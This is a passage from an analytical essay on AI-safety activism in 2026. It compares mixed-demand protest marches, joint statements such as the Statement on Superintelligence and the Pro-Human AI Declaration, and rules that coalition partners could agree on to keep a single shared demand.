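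The July march is the best example so far of a mixed crowd making one request. rf-news' *San Francisco* puts the turnout at about 350 and names six groups behind the march, including PauseAI, QuitGPT and Stop AI. Many marchers were worried about jobs, and Financial Express also mentions rents and environmental harm. One sign read "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" and another "Stop slop".

At least one person, Sloan, joined the march because it made one specific request that the companies could conceivably meet. He has been thinking about the technology for ten years, doesn't want to outlaw language models, and says he wouldn't have joined a march about the diffuse idea that AI is bad. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher at the march, similarly supported the technology's potential but worried about the speed of development, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI,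 Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

Journalists reported the demand accurately but placed it in a different context. Financial Express gave the demand in full, under a headline that connected the march to layoffs. Hindustan Times called Stop the AI Race an "anti A.I. movement" and then explained that the group's proposal would leave existing AI systems in use. People who read past the headlines could find out what the marchers wanted, which London's mixture of speeches had not made possible. People who read only the headline would probably have thought the protest was about jobs or AI in general.

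The organizers haven't stuck to Trazzi's plan to win over lab staff. In July he led chants with expletives about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. In September the marchers called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They also asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted only about two dozen marchers.

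By November, Stop the AI Race had moved from asking companies for promises to asking for a treaty, with rallies in about 20 cities just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet. Leicht predicted that a movement would struggle to change its requests because members would feel betrayed. The group changed its main request within eight months and still got 150 people to march in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris. This is only mild evidence against him, since a promise to pause and a treaty have the same purpose. It would be harder to move the same people from a pause to, for example, faster deployment with better audits.

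The protesters on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, had no agreed demand. In New York, about 30 people held signs opposing technology companies, immigration enforcement and war, and calling for a freeze on AI, according to Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026). A New York legislator would have had no obvious way to satisfy that crowd. In San Francisco, the protesters split into two groups outside Anthropic's headquarters. A representative of Ban RSI asked for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

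### What does a signature commit anyone to?

Joint statements have drawn a much wider range of people than the marches have. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists reached a broad consensus that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

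The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. A short introduction mentioned several concerns, from economic obsolescence to extinction, so signers could support the prohibition for different reasons.

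The statement's demand is very close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. It is also narrower than a pause, because companies could keep training better models as long as they stayed short of superintelligence. Nobody has said what share of scientists would make a consensus, or who would decide that a model in training was going to become superintelligent. A company could sign the statement, insist that it was only building a very good assistant, and keep developing its models.

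The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, which the Future of Life Institute also supported, has a much longer platform. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34 principles under five headings, covering human control, concentrated power, the human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. Bannon signed this one too, as did the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026).

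The declaration shows that a package doesn't always drive people away, at least when all they have to do is sign. But a long list makes it harder to hold signers to any one item. A senator could vote in line with 33 of the 34 principles and fairly claim a good record, even if existential-risk campaigners cared only about the missing one. The Statement on Superintelligence contains a single demand, a prohibition, so a senator who opposed it would have no other items to cite in her defense.

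Neither document obliges a signer to give money, attend a meeting or vote for a bill. That explains much of the variety of signers, since Bannon and a teachers' union can sign the same document without ever having to work together. Campaigners could make the signatures more useful by following up with a more demanding request. They could ask each politician who signed to sponsor a bill, or ask each union to spend one lobbying day on the prohibition, and publish the answers.

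Some signers and sympathizers have gone further. The Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, and the scheduled speakers included Sanders, Bannon, Senator Marsha Blackburn and the heads of the AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers. At the assembly, according to Common Dreams, Sanders called for a complete ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator had clear rules in place. Representative Greg Casar also wanted a ban.

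Sanders and Casar had already introduced a bill, separate from Sanders's data-center moratorium, to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to the title of a press release linked on Irreplaceable's walkout page. So at least one leading populist was willing to give superintelligence its own bill after first including it in a package. He still has the earlier bill, though, and the new one will need Republican votes as well.

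The nuclear freeze campaign showed that support on paper can mean little, but it still has admirers. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) looks to it for lessons on how to tame AI.

### Separate groups for separate constituencies

To avoid the problem, Leicht recommends a mix of organizations rather than a common movement. Each would speak for a narrow constituency, such as workers, artists or young people, on the AI issue that concerns it most. His model is Encode, which used its standing as a youth group to make progress on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children.

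Leicht sees several advantages in giving a group a narrow purpose. Outsiders find it harder to take over. If the group embarrasses itself, politicians won't blame AI safety, because they don't think of the group as a safety group. And when a bill matters to several of these groups, they can still combine their political influence, as the groups that fought the moratorium on state AI laws did.

The obvious weakness is that no constituency on Leicht's list has extinction as its issue, since artists will campaign for artists and parents for children. If funders followed his advice to dissociate from movement-building, advocacy on existential risk would depend on experts who talk to officials. Leicht doesn't see this as much of a loss because he thinks those experts are credible and the public already supports regulation. He may be right about audits and transparency rules, but his argument is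 much less convincing for a pause.

His plan could also lead to the accusation he wants to avoid. Suppose a safety funder pays for a new artists' group and hopes that nobody will connect it with AI safety. A journalist who finds the connection has a better story than if the funder had paid for a group called Stop Superintelligence. Protos attacked Irreplaceable on similar grounds, pointing out that it offered organizers $2,000 a week and did not disclose its donors. Groups that had members and an agenda before any safety funder arrived, as the Teamsters did, are much less vulnerable to this.

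Encode's work suggests a way to repair the plan. Encode represents young people but also helped organize "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement by AI company employees, so an organization can apparently speak for a constituency on one issue and still work on frontier AI. Leicht's network could also include a group for people who mainly fear extinction. PauseAI UK is already fairly close to that. It presents itself as a movement about human-level and superhuman AI, and Miller thinks it is harder for the group to weaken a demand that is in its name. But it is also campaigning for a British law on AI companies' liability, so a group with one main demand may still have several smaller ones.

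### Rules that partners could agree on

PauseAI had a demand at the London march, but the march as a whole had none. The simplest remedy is for every partner to adopt a shared demand in writing before anyone announces the event. The demand should name who has to act and what they have to do. "Dario Amodei should promise to pause if his competitors do" meets this standard, unlike "slow down." A partner that won't sign can still send people, but the organizers would know not to count it as a supporter of the demand.

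Groups are also better off keeping their own names, because a joint name can outlast the agreement behind it. PauseAI and Pull the Plug called their February event the March Against the Machines, and Pull the Plug has used the title again for its December march, whose list of issues goes well beyond a pause. PauseAI's supporters might assume it is the same campaign. Separate names also let an existential-risk group say it isn't responsible for what a partner does, though outsiders won't always tell the groups apart.

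Hazelden thought that speakers set the tone of a march more than individual marchers do, and the London speeches support his view. Partners could agree on the list of speakers and ask each one to finish with the shared request. Kent could still have talked about Apple if she had ended by explaining why its behavior was a reason to want audited pauses. Some speakers would refuse, and a union leader might not want anyone approving her speech. But speakers can also stray from the demand when a group protests without partners. One attendee at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 recalled that the most gifted speaker was a woman who condemned what AI companies were doing to Palestinians.

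People who agree on one demand should be free to disagree publicly about the rest. Otherwise safety groups would have to keep quiet when a partner repeats a false claim about water. Fournes expressed mild disagreement in London when he told the crowd that they didn't all agree. After the march, PauseAI UK's members argued at length about the word "techbro", and those who opposed the word seem to have won. Sharper public disagreement could give journalists a story about a split, so partners would need to expect some criticism from each other and not treat it as betrayal.

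The hardest thing to agree on is when a partner should leave. A group that waits until it is unhappy will probably stay too long, because by then it has friends in the coalition and has told its donors about the alliance. It can avoid some of this by announcing at the start what would make it leave. Stop the AI Race, for example, could say now that it will leave Irreplaceable's coalition if the shared federal agenda planned for 2027 contains no limit on frontier training. That would also make its threat to leave more believable when bargaining starts.

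But National Nurses United could make the same threat about rules for AI in hospitals, and Food & Water Watch could make it about data centers. If all 22 partners did this, the coalition would end up with the kind of package Yudkowsky and Soares warn against. A coalition with one demand therefore needs a narrower exit rule, under which partners may leave if the others weaken or abandon the shared demand but can't threaten to leave to get their own demands added. Nurses would accept that rule only if they wanted the shared demand enough to march for it without getting anything else in return.
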